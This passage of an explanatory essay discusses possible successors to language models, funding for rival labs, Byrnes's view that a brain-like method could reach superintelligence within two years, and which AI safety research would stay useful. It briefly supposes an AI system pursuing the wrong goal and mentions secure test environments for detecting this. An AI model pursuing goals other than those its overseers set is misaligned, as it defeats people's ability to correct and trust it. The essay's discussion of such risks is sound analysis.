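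A successor to language models that combined neural networks with explicit symbols, as Marcus and Cao propose, could make some of the reasoning easier to follow. But investors are mostly backing other methods. Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026, compared with over $1 billion each for AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence.

Regulation designed for language models might also work poorly for whatever replaces them. Byrnes guesses that the kind of AI he expects to succeed them could train to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and knowing what the largest data centres were doing would help governments only a little. He also thinks a pause on very large training runs could backfire if language models are a dead end, because researchers would put more effort into finding better algorithms. Those working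 on a replacement could present themselves as allies of people who want to stop language models.

There is little evidence that such a small machine would be enough. The ImageNet network ran on ordinary gaming graphics cards, so a breakthrough can start on inexpensive hardware. But the learned systems that later matched specialists needed far more computing power. The companies now trying to replace language models are also raising billions, which suggests they expect to need more than a single graphics card.

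Byrnes's most worrying claim is that a new method could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most, because a method that does not copy people has to do most of its learning before it looks impressive. His example is AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

Neural networks gave much more warning. Banks were using them to read cheques sixteen years before the ImageNet result, but few people paid attention. A successor to language models might therefore be visible years in advance in some narrow commercial use. But a bust could leave fewer people looking for it, since research funding tends to fall along with investment.

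Byrnes wants safety researchers to start on the next method while it still seems irrelevant, and he studies the brain for that reason. This is a gamble, because the next method may not resemble the brain, and language models are what people use now. Some work would be useful either way, such as building secure test environments for AI systems and finding ways to notice when a system is pursuing the wrong goal. Work that depends on a model thinking in English is the most likely to become obsolete, as MYCIN's WHY command did.
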